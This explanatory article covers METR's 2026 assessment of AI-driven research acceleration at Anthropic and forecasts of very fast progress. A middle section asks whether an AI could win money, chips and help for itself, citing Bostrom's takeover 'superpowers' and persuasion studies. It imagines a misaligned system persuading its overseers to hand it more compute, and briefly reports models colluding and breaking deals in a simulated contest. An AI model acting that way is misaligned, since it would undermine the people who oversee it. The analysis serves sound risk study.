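AI companies usually keep private the data needed to separate the effects of better software from those of larger budgets. METR, which tests AI models, saw a good deal of this data at Anthropic, where a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results.

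Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and an answer that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

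### The measured speed-up

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which relies heavily on the company's internal benchmarks. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to decide which models to include and how to model the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Other choices gave figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

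Unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely. METR dated each internal model from the day most employees could use it, and these models kept to the faster pace. The released models alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier.

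The choice of starting period, however, could exaggerate the later rise, because Anthropic progressed fairly slowly before late 2025. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the speedup fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap, which are that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's models also now solve most of the benchmark tasks, which makes further gains harder to measure. METR's published estimates all show some acceleration, but they vary widely, with a doubling in the middle of the range.

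### Why progress sped up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI assistance played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That figure is a judgement, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a percentage. One of them told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

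In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Amdahl's law predicts this shift, because when one part of a process speeds up, the remaining parts increasingly limit the overall pace.

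AI has sped up research at Anthropic mostly as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff had seen "signs of life". Research can therefore speed up well before AI can do all of it.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and that it expected no serious shortage of computing power for experiments. But Anthropic has contracts for much more computing power in that year, so we can't tell from the forecast how the company would fare with only the chips it has now.

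### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

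Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, who is also responsible for the company's safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

Outsiders can examine the AECI result and argue about the choice of models, but they cannot examine the 80% figure or the finding about bottlenecks in the same way, and these matter more for judging what limits research. Publishing all the redacted evidence might not settle these questions, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both METR and Anthropic uncertain. Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable.

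An earlier case shows how much redaction can change a reader's impression. In the public version of a risk report, Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version gave a central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

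A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress, if AI plausibly caused it, as a sign of greater danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

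### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) estimates the researchers' speedup in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The first step is to separate the effect of better methods from that of more training compute. Suppose each used to triple every year, so effective compute grew ninefold. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year. If training compute still only triples, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three triplings a year instead of one, or three times as fast. Cotra thinks the true speedup in methods is about 2.5 to 3 times, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration.

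The second step treats researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments as separate inputs. Cotra gives the two equal weight and assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. With compute held fixed, the pace at which methods improve then rises with the square root of labour, so doubling the pace takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

The third step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. A company that makes two or three years of improvements in one year also uses up the easy ideas two or three times as fast, so the uplift from AI must keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that researchers now need to be about ten times as productive, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

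An example shows where a number like ten could come from. Suppose the efficiency of methods was tripling every year until AI doubled that pace six months ago. Methods are now 3 times as efficient as they were then, instead of 1.7 times. If the return to research is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, and λ is also 1, further progress now takes about 1.7 times as much research effort as it otherwise would. Keeping up the doubled pace takes twice that, or about 3.5 times the effort. Because labour has only half the weight, this requires about 12 (3.5²) times as much labour. If AI had tripled the pace instead, it would require 81 times as much.

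By Cotra's figures, AI assistance that makes researchers ten times as productive only doubles the pace of overall progress. Their experiments still have to run, the next improvements are harder to find, and training compute grows no faster than before.

The arithmetic also bears on how well labour can replace compute. With equal weights and a σ of 0.71, tripling the pace of software progress would take 22 times the labour instead of nine. With a σ of 0.5, no amount of labour could do it, because the pace could at most double. So if methods are improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, the lowest factory estimates of σ are probably too low for AI research, but only if experiment compute has grown no faster than before, which is doubtful.

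### Do Anthropic's staff feel ten times as productive?

In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff voted with emoji on how much AI sped up their own work. The average answer in October was about twelvefold for the most capable internal model. Cotra notes that this is close to tenfold, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The two numbers may also measure different things. Cotra's tenfold uplift means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a similar definition to the fourfold uplift that staff reported in the spring. Under that definition, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour. Ryan Greenblatt, its author, thought it very unlikely that AI was helping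 that much. Someone who writes code twelve times as fast but spends half the day in meetings has far less than a twelvefold uplift in this sense.

People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median reported gain from AI tools was threefold in speed but only 1.4- to 2-fold in value. If Anthropic's staff were describing speed and the same ratio applied to them, the twelvefold figure would fall to between six- and eightfold. That would still be within Cotra's range of four to nine, before the allowance for harder ideas. But METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of its questions.

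The amount of code merged is a check that does not depend on anyone's feelings. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies a researcher uplift of more than twofold from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with this result, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Even if Kwa is right, a twofold uplift is far smaller than a tenfold one.

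A twelvefold uplift would not by itself mean that AI progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, continued acceleration requires research effort to rise by about 15% for each extra ECI point. Staff reported a fourfold uplift in March and a twelvefold one in October. If effective compute had kept growing fifteenfold a year, models would have gained about 10 ECI points over those seven months, so the uplift would have grown by about 11% per point, less than the required 15%. If progress had been twice as fast, the uplift would have grown by only 5–6% per point. The comparison is rough because the two polls asked different groups in different ways, but it supports the same conclusion as the earlier estimate.

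### More chips for experiments

Cotra's second step assumes that only labour sped up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would also want more chips to test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but did not rule out faster growth in research compute.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

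pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

It is another version of the formula with a σ of 1 and slightly more weight on labour. If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive and chips cost the same however many the company buys, the company does best to buy *K* times as much research compute. The pace of research then also rises *K*-fold.

Suppose software progress has become 2.5 times as fast. If research compute had stayed on its old trend, labour would have had to become 5.3 times as productive, because 5.3^0.55 is 2.5. If the company had instead increased both by the same factor, each would have had to rise only 2.5-fold. Labour would have contributed a factor of 2.5^0.55, or 1.66, and compute a factor of 2.5^0.45, or 1.51, which multiply to 2.5.

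The exponents also divide the credit, 55% to labour and 45% to compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, applies this division to METR's 80%. This gives AI 44% of the credit for the acceleration and research compute 36%, leaving 20% unexplained.

If each doubling of research compute makes additional chips much more expensive, Anthropic will buy fewer, and labour will deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that labour's share of the joint contribution would reach 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rose 2.5-fold with every doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment to its compute allocation after a year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by such a slow adjustment, because allocating compute is one of the main things AI companies think about.

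Chips were scarce in 2026, though, and Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term contracts. Its accounts allow a rough estimate of how far it adjusted. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's total compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At fourfold a year, spending rises 2.8-fold in nine months. Anthropic's annualized spending on research and training compute rose about 4.7-fold from 2025 to the first half of 2026, periods whose midpoints are nine months apart. This was about 1.7 times the increase expected from the trend.

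The table shows what different amounts of extra research compute would imply if software progress is 2.5 times as fast. The last column leaves 20% for other causes, as Tadepalli does.

| Research compute compared with its old trend | Rise in labour needed | Labour's part of the joint contribution | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.3× | 100% | 80% |
| 1.7× (rough estimate from spending) | 3.4× | 74% | 59% |
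| 2.5× (Tadepalli's rule) | 2.5× | 55% | 44% |
| 4× | 1.7× | 32% | 26% |

The spending figures imply that AI's share is about 60%, between METR's estimate and Tadepalli's. Chip rental prices rose over this period, so compute probably grew less than spending did, and AI's share was probably larger. But the figures also include final training runs, and the 2025 figure is an outside estimate.

AI's share also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. METR's 80% would be nearly right if labour had a weight of 0.9, but Tadepalli notes that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests a much lower weight. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate gives compute two-thirds of the weight, and under Tadepalli's rule that would reduce AI's share to about 27%.

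METR could also reply that AI caused the extra spending. By Tadepalli's own account, Anthropic buys more research compute because AI has given its researchers more ideas to test. Without AI, its researchers would have been slower and Anthropic would have had no reason to run so many more experiments. Some of the research compute also runs Claude, so that portion is part of the AI labour.

This reply answers a different question from METR's, which is how much slower progress would be without AI assistance. AI may deserve most of the credit for that difference. Tadepalli's division is more relevant to what would happen if a company had the AI but couldn't get the extra chips. In the example, software progress would then be 1.66 times as fast as before instead of 2.5 times. If methods previously accounted for two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, overall progress would be about 1.4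 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast. Tadepalli concludes that the argument favours regulations that restrict research compute.

### The data that would decide it

Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing its monthly research compute since early 2024, with separate figures for experiments, final training runs and running AI researchers. If experiment compute stayed close to its old trend after October 2025, METR's 80% figure would be easier to defend. If it rose above the trend as much as researchers' productivity did, Tadepalli would be right about the split.

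Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate their compute and how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic also promises to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these figures from inside the company. The evaluators would need figures from earlier years too, to see what changed when progress sped up.

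Even a full record would leave the weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute uncertain, because the two probably rose together. Trials like those Cunningham and colleagues propose could help to estimate the weights. If a team's researchers became five times as productive while its experiment compute stayed on its old trend, Greenblatt's formula implies that its methods would still improve about 2.4 times as fast. If they improved only 1.5 times as fast, experiments would limit progress much more than either Cotra or Tadepalli assumes.

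## Could an AI system win money, hardware and help for itself?

An AI system that runs short of chips might be able to get more itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that a capable enough system could talk people into helping it or earn the money to buy what it lacks. If so, the shortages described so far might delay such a system without stopping it.

### Bostrom's argument

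*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's chapter summary, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI gain control of the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. The AI would not need all six at the start, because one that was very good at AI research, for example, could give itself social skills.

As a claim about resources, the argument needs four things to be true. The system must be much better than people at persuading others or running businesses. It must be skilled enough to raise the very large sums that AI research needs. The money must buy chips soon enough to matter. And the system must reach this level of skill on the hardware it already has.

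Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A system with economic superpowers could get resources almost by definition, but a system short of chips might never develop them. A German university seminar's reconstruction of Bostrom's book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, includes the premise that the system has "the cognitive and physical means" to control any resource on Earth, but a system short of hardware lacks the physical means.

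The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that more intelligence doesn't necessarily bring more power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't rule over them. The elephant is a poor model for a system that can write, program and use the internet. But a reader in the same discussion adds that people 20,000 years ago had roughly our intelligence and very little of our power, because most of our power comes from knowledge and tools built up since then. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of that knowledge, but people still own the tools.

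### Changing people's minds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in Britain talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. On average, the AI moved opinions 9.4 points further than a control group's, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained.

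Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, raising an effect from 10 points to 20 would take about two million times as much compute. Post-training improved persuasiveness with far less compute. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points. A model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o when the team had it draft at least twelve replies each time and send the one that a second model rated most persuasive.

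*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, which older models had only matched.

AI systems have also persuaded people more effectively than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI. Professional canvassers trailed the AI by 5.9 points. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters did better than the AI's average.

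Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It answered almost at once with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

### From a donation to an investment

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 people in which a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 13 and 20 percentage points. Giving people facts was the most effective way to change their opinions but the least effective way to get them to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause.

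AI can also persuade people to give small sums. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that AI-written donation appeals outperformed human-written ones. In the last experiment with expert persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity.

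At 21 pence per conversation, it would take about 100,000 ten-minute conversations to buy computing power equal to one H100, based on what the Abilene data centre cost. Larger gifts would still buy little computing power. The canvassers' firm raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. An AI that tripled this would have collected roughly $3 million in seven years, enough for about a hundred H100-equivalents.

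A billion-dollar investment is a very different decision. The participants didn't know the persuader, decided alone within minutes and risked a pound at most. A large investor has a board, lawyers and auditors, who may take months to review the deal. The AI's speed would matter much less over that time, because a human team can also produce more documents than the investor can read.

Auditors also check facts, which the participants did badly. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive versions of the AI made inaccurate claims about 30% of the time. In the study with experts, people were about equally likely to think a persuader had made things up whether few or many of its claims were false. An investor who checked the claims would catch more of the false ones. But an AI might not need to lie, because telling one model to use invented facts did not make it more persuasive. Checks on investments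 also fail sometimes. Bernard Madoff's fraud ran for many years and cost investors billions of dollars before it collapsed in 2008.

Persuasion also wears off. In the study with experts, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and its effect on donations had disappeared when participants chose again, about four and a half months later. A signed contract would protect the AI if a backer changed their mind, but a lender who pays in stages could still stop paying.

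Past fundraising suggests that results persuade investors more than eloquence does. Sam Altman met disbelief when he sought $7 trillion. Anthropic raised $91.6 billion after publishing accounts that showed its revenue multiplying.

Persuasion could matter more inside an AI company, where managers can move chips from one project to another overnight without a board vote or an audit. An AI system that leads research already advises those managers on which experiments to run. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong aims could use persuasion on the people who check it. A system that persuaded managers to give it more of the company's chips would gain computing power without spending money or building anything.

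### Running a business

An AI might instead earn the money. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claude into selling metal cubes far below cost.

A second phase used newer models and gave them better tools for checking costs and suppliers. Anthropic (2025) reported that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. But people still stocked the shelves, approved every purchase and rescued the agents from bad deals. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to agree until another employee told them that American law bans such contracts.

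Andon Labs also runs a simulated version. An agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on the money it has at the end, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported on a contest in which three models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182. Competition may have lowered that score, so it is not directly comparable with the human estimate.

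AI agents have done worse at running real shops. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave a Gemini-based agent called Mona $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Mona arranged the electricity, obtained permits and advertised for staff. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, apparently because it forgot earlier orders. By mid-May it had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

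Some of that was the cost of setting up, but the café was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, just running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

Another agent, Luna, received $100,000 and a three-year lease to run a shop in San Francisco, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Five months later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to a visitor's report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

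Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). An agent can interview job applicants, but a person or company has to sign the contract and own the bank account. Any money the agent earns belongs to that person or company, so the agent can spend it only as the owner allows.

Running a shop is a hard test for AI because margins are small and much of the work is physical. Models are far better at writing software, and customers already pay for this on a huge scale. But an agent selling software would compete with everyone else who can rent the same model, so customers would have little reason to pay it much more than the price of the tokens used to write the software. To make large profits, an agent would need to be clearly better than any model its customers could rent, as an unreleased model might be.

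An AI system might also do well in financial markets. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader imagined a trading system that collected trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would shut down its stock markets before it let one trader dominate them that much.

### What a large cluster costs

The table compares these sums with the cost of computing power at Abilene, about $31,000 for each H100-equivalent.

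| Sum of money | Amount | H100-equivalents it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5's average balance after a simulated year | $11,182 | 0.4 |
| Estimate for a strong human strategy | $63,000 | 2 |
| Luna's starting money | $100,000 | 3 |
| Rent of the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations | $160 million | 5,200 |
| Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 550,000 |
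| The whole Abilene site | $32 billion | 1,019,000 |

Small sums can still pay for some research. The Claude agents' AI safety project in April used about $18,000 of compute, and Opus 5's balance would cover more than half of that. But a skilled vending-machine operator would need about 500,000 years to pay for the Abilene data center.

An agent that reinvested its profits would need less time. Going from $63,000 to $32 billion takes about nineteen doublings. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, or about three and a half doublings, in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the agent would need more than five years. Anthropic grew that fast with billions of dollars from investors and one of the world's best models to sell.

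### When the company does the buying

An AI system can gain money and hardware without planning to or acting on its own, because a better model attracts both through the economic loop described earlier.

This route already works at the necessary scale, but people keep control of the chips. An agent acting alone could hardly compete for them. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month in rent, and Opus 5's vending-machine balance would cover 23 seconds of that.

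Using other people's computers without permission would be illegal and, like renting, would not add to the world's supply of chips. Total computing power would grow faster only if somebody designed better chips or made more of them.

### Better chips

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops besides the software loop. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips. Either could strengthen a software loop too weak to sustain an acceleration on its own.

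The chip-technology loop is slower than the software loop because a company can't install a new design on the chips it already owns. It has to wait for new chips, and sometimes for a new manufacturing process.

After that, a better design can spread quickly because the industry is growing so fast. The chips Nvidia sells in 2026 should have more computing power than all the chips sold before them. If they were twice as fast, the world's total at the end of 2026 would be about 50% larger. AI systems that design better chips could therefore, after a delay, speed up growth in computing power without new factories.

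### Factories and robots

Making more chips takes more factories, which people currently build and equip. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if AI and skilful robots could do nearly all of this work. Robots could mine materials, make parts, assemble more robots and build more factories. Until now, adding machines has brought diminishing gains because people still had to run them. Without that limit, an industrial base could keep doubling. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion and expect it to speed up, since a larger population of AI systems would also find ways to make the factories more efficient.

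The two main obstacles they see are teaching robots to move as flexibly as people and making robots cheaply. Better AI would help directly with the first. They compare the general dexterity of robots in 2025 to a very drunk person's, although a surgical robot under human control can already peel a quail's egg without breaking the membrane inside.

Costs usually fall as an industry gains experience. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that solar panels have become more than 200 times cheaper per watt since 1976, while the total installed has grown more than 100,000-fold. The price therefore fell by about 27% each time the total doubled. If robots followed the same pattern, making them ten times cheaper would require the total number ever built to double about seven times, growing roughly 150-fold.

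People would have to build the first of these robots, perhaps with AI directing them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect a fairly gradual start.

Even with good robots, each doubling would take as long as building and equipping another set of factories. Production can grow only as fast as its slowest essential part. A thousand new data centres are of little use without memory chips, and making more memory chips requires more of the machines that make them. Suppose, for illustration, that the slowest part took three years to double. A thousandfold increase, which is ten doublings, would then take thirty years. If robots cut each doubling to six months, the same increase would take five years.

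Research on chips and robots also needs laboratories and physical experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore give physical inputs 30% of the weight in research and thinking 70%. If the number of laboratories stayed fixed, thinking would have to grow about 43% faster to sustain the same growth in technology. They suggest that AI could also reuse old data, simulate some experiments and design the rest carefully. But their formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. At the lower values found in factories, a fixed number of laboratories would cap the pace.

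### How far are the physical limits?

The laws of physics leave a great deal of room for all three loops. Davidson and colleagues call their estimates rough. The estimates are in factors of ten and leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Better software | 10¹³ |
| Better chips | 10⁶, of which about 200-fold with current technology |
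| More chips, using energy collected on Earth | 10⁵ |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | a further 10⁹ |

Davidson and colleagues base their software estimate on the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ operations during a lifetime of learning. They expected GPT-6 to need about 10²⁹ operations for training. If each of those were as useful as one of the brain's, training could become at least 10⁵ times as efficient. It could also become more efficient than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution did not design the brain for science. Davidson and colleagues guess that this adds a further factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹², and they use the middle of the resulting range.

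The starting point now looks too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If one of these is as capable as the hypothetical GPT-6, the gap to the brain is at most a hundredfold, and the same method gives about 10¹⁰ instead of 10¹³. That is still a very large room for improvement, but developers may already have used up some of it.

The estimate for chips is based on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Davidson and colleagues assume that each arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, which allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. When they published their estimate, chips performed about 10¹³ operations per joule. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed this limit, but nobody knows whether it can work at scale.

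Energy limits the number of chips. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and Davidson and colleagues think this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as people now use. Together, these two increases would give AI 300,000 times as much power.

Neither physical limit is likely to matter soon. If software efficiency kept tripling each year, a 10¹³-fold improvement would take about 27 years, and a 10¹⁰-fold improvement about 21. Increasing the power for AI 300,000-fold would take about eighteen doublings, or 54 years if each took three years. Even if each took six months, it would take nine years.

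## How do forecasts of very fast progress treat these limits?

Several of the best-known forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that companies will get no extra chips while it happens, and that the progress will come from AI researchers finding better methods on existing hardware. Other forecasters assume that growth in computing power slows, and estimate how long this would delay AI progress.

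### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an American company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. This system can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. In the scenario's supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that superintelligence would arrive about a year later, with wide error margins. They assumed training compute would not grow in the meantime.

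Nearly all the progress in that year would therefore have to come from better software. AI researchers the forecasters interviewed thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by only 40%. Davidson and Houlden review the scenario's figures in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). One part of its analysis allowed for compute bottlenecks and still estimated that a superhuman coder would speed up software progress 5-fold and a superhuman researcher 417-fold.

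The 417-fold speedup is possible only if any bottleneck is weak. In the substitution formula with equal weights, no amount of labour can speed up research that much unless σ is about 0.9 or higher, well above the values found in factories. The formula does not account for a superhuman researcher's better judgement, but such a researcher's experiments would still need chips.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that by February 2026 progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. A lack of money or chips doesn't seem to have caused the shortfall. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, and compute was growing mostly as expected, although probably no company had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's.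 AI's help with research was further behind, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated how much it already helped in early 2025.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also calculated the effect of slower growth in training compute and staff. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. They expected growth in both inputs to slow, which moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030, a delay of about a year for superintelligence in their model.

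### From behind schedule to ahead of it

The forecasters have since moved their dates in both directions, mostly because of evidence about how well AI writes code. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than their earlier model, partly because they now expected a smaller speed-up from AI that could do only some of the work. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 because the length of task AI could complete was doubling faster than the forecasters had thought (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, they shortened their timelines slightly and began to use company revenue and how much AI helps programmers as evidence too (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

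METR's assessment of Anthropic then changed the forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they infer from the doubled pace and AI's estimated 80% share of the acceleration that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 is about 1.74). That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

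All six forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather do without human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The table shows the forecast arrival dates for the superhuman researcher by method.

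| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift for each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up today | February 2027 |

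The full model gives the earliest date because it includes the extra speed from further automation. Its date is later if AI's effect was already 1.2-fold in May 2026, because that implies slower growth since then.

Extending the trend assumes that its causes will continue, including the rapid growth in the number of chips Anthropic had throughout this period. That assumption is fairly safe for 2027, because companies have already signed contracts for much of the computing power they will use, but it is riskier for later dates.

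How much of the acceleration is credited to AI matters sooner. If extra research compute caused part of it, as Tadepalli argues, AI's share falls from 80% to between 44% and 60%, and its effect on the pace falls from 1.7-fold to about 1.4- or 1.5-fold. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions.

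### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden start later, when AI has taken over all of a company's research. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and that each system is as capable as the person but thinks 30 times as fast, so cognitive labour rises 900-fold. They hold the company's compute constant from then on.

They think this would probably (about 60%) produce more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and they put the chance of more than ten years of progress at about 20%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, and they attribute half of that progress to growing compute. With compute fixed, software has to supply all the progress, so it must improve six times as fast as usual to produce three years of progress in one.

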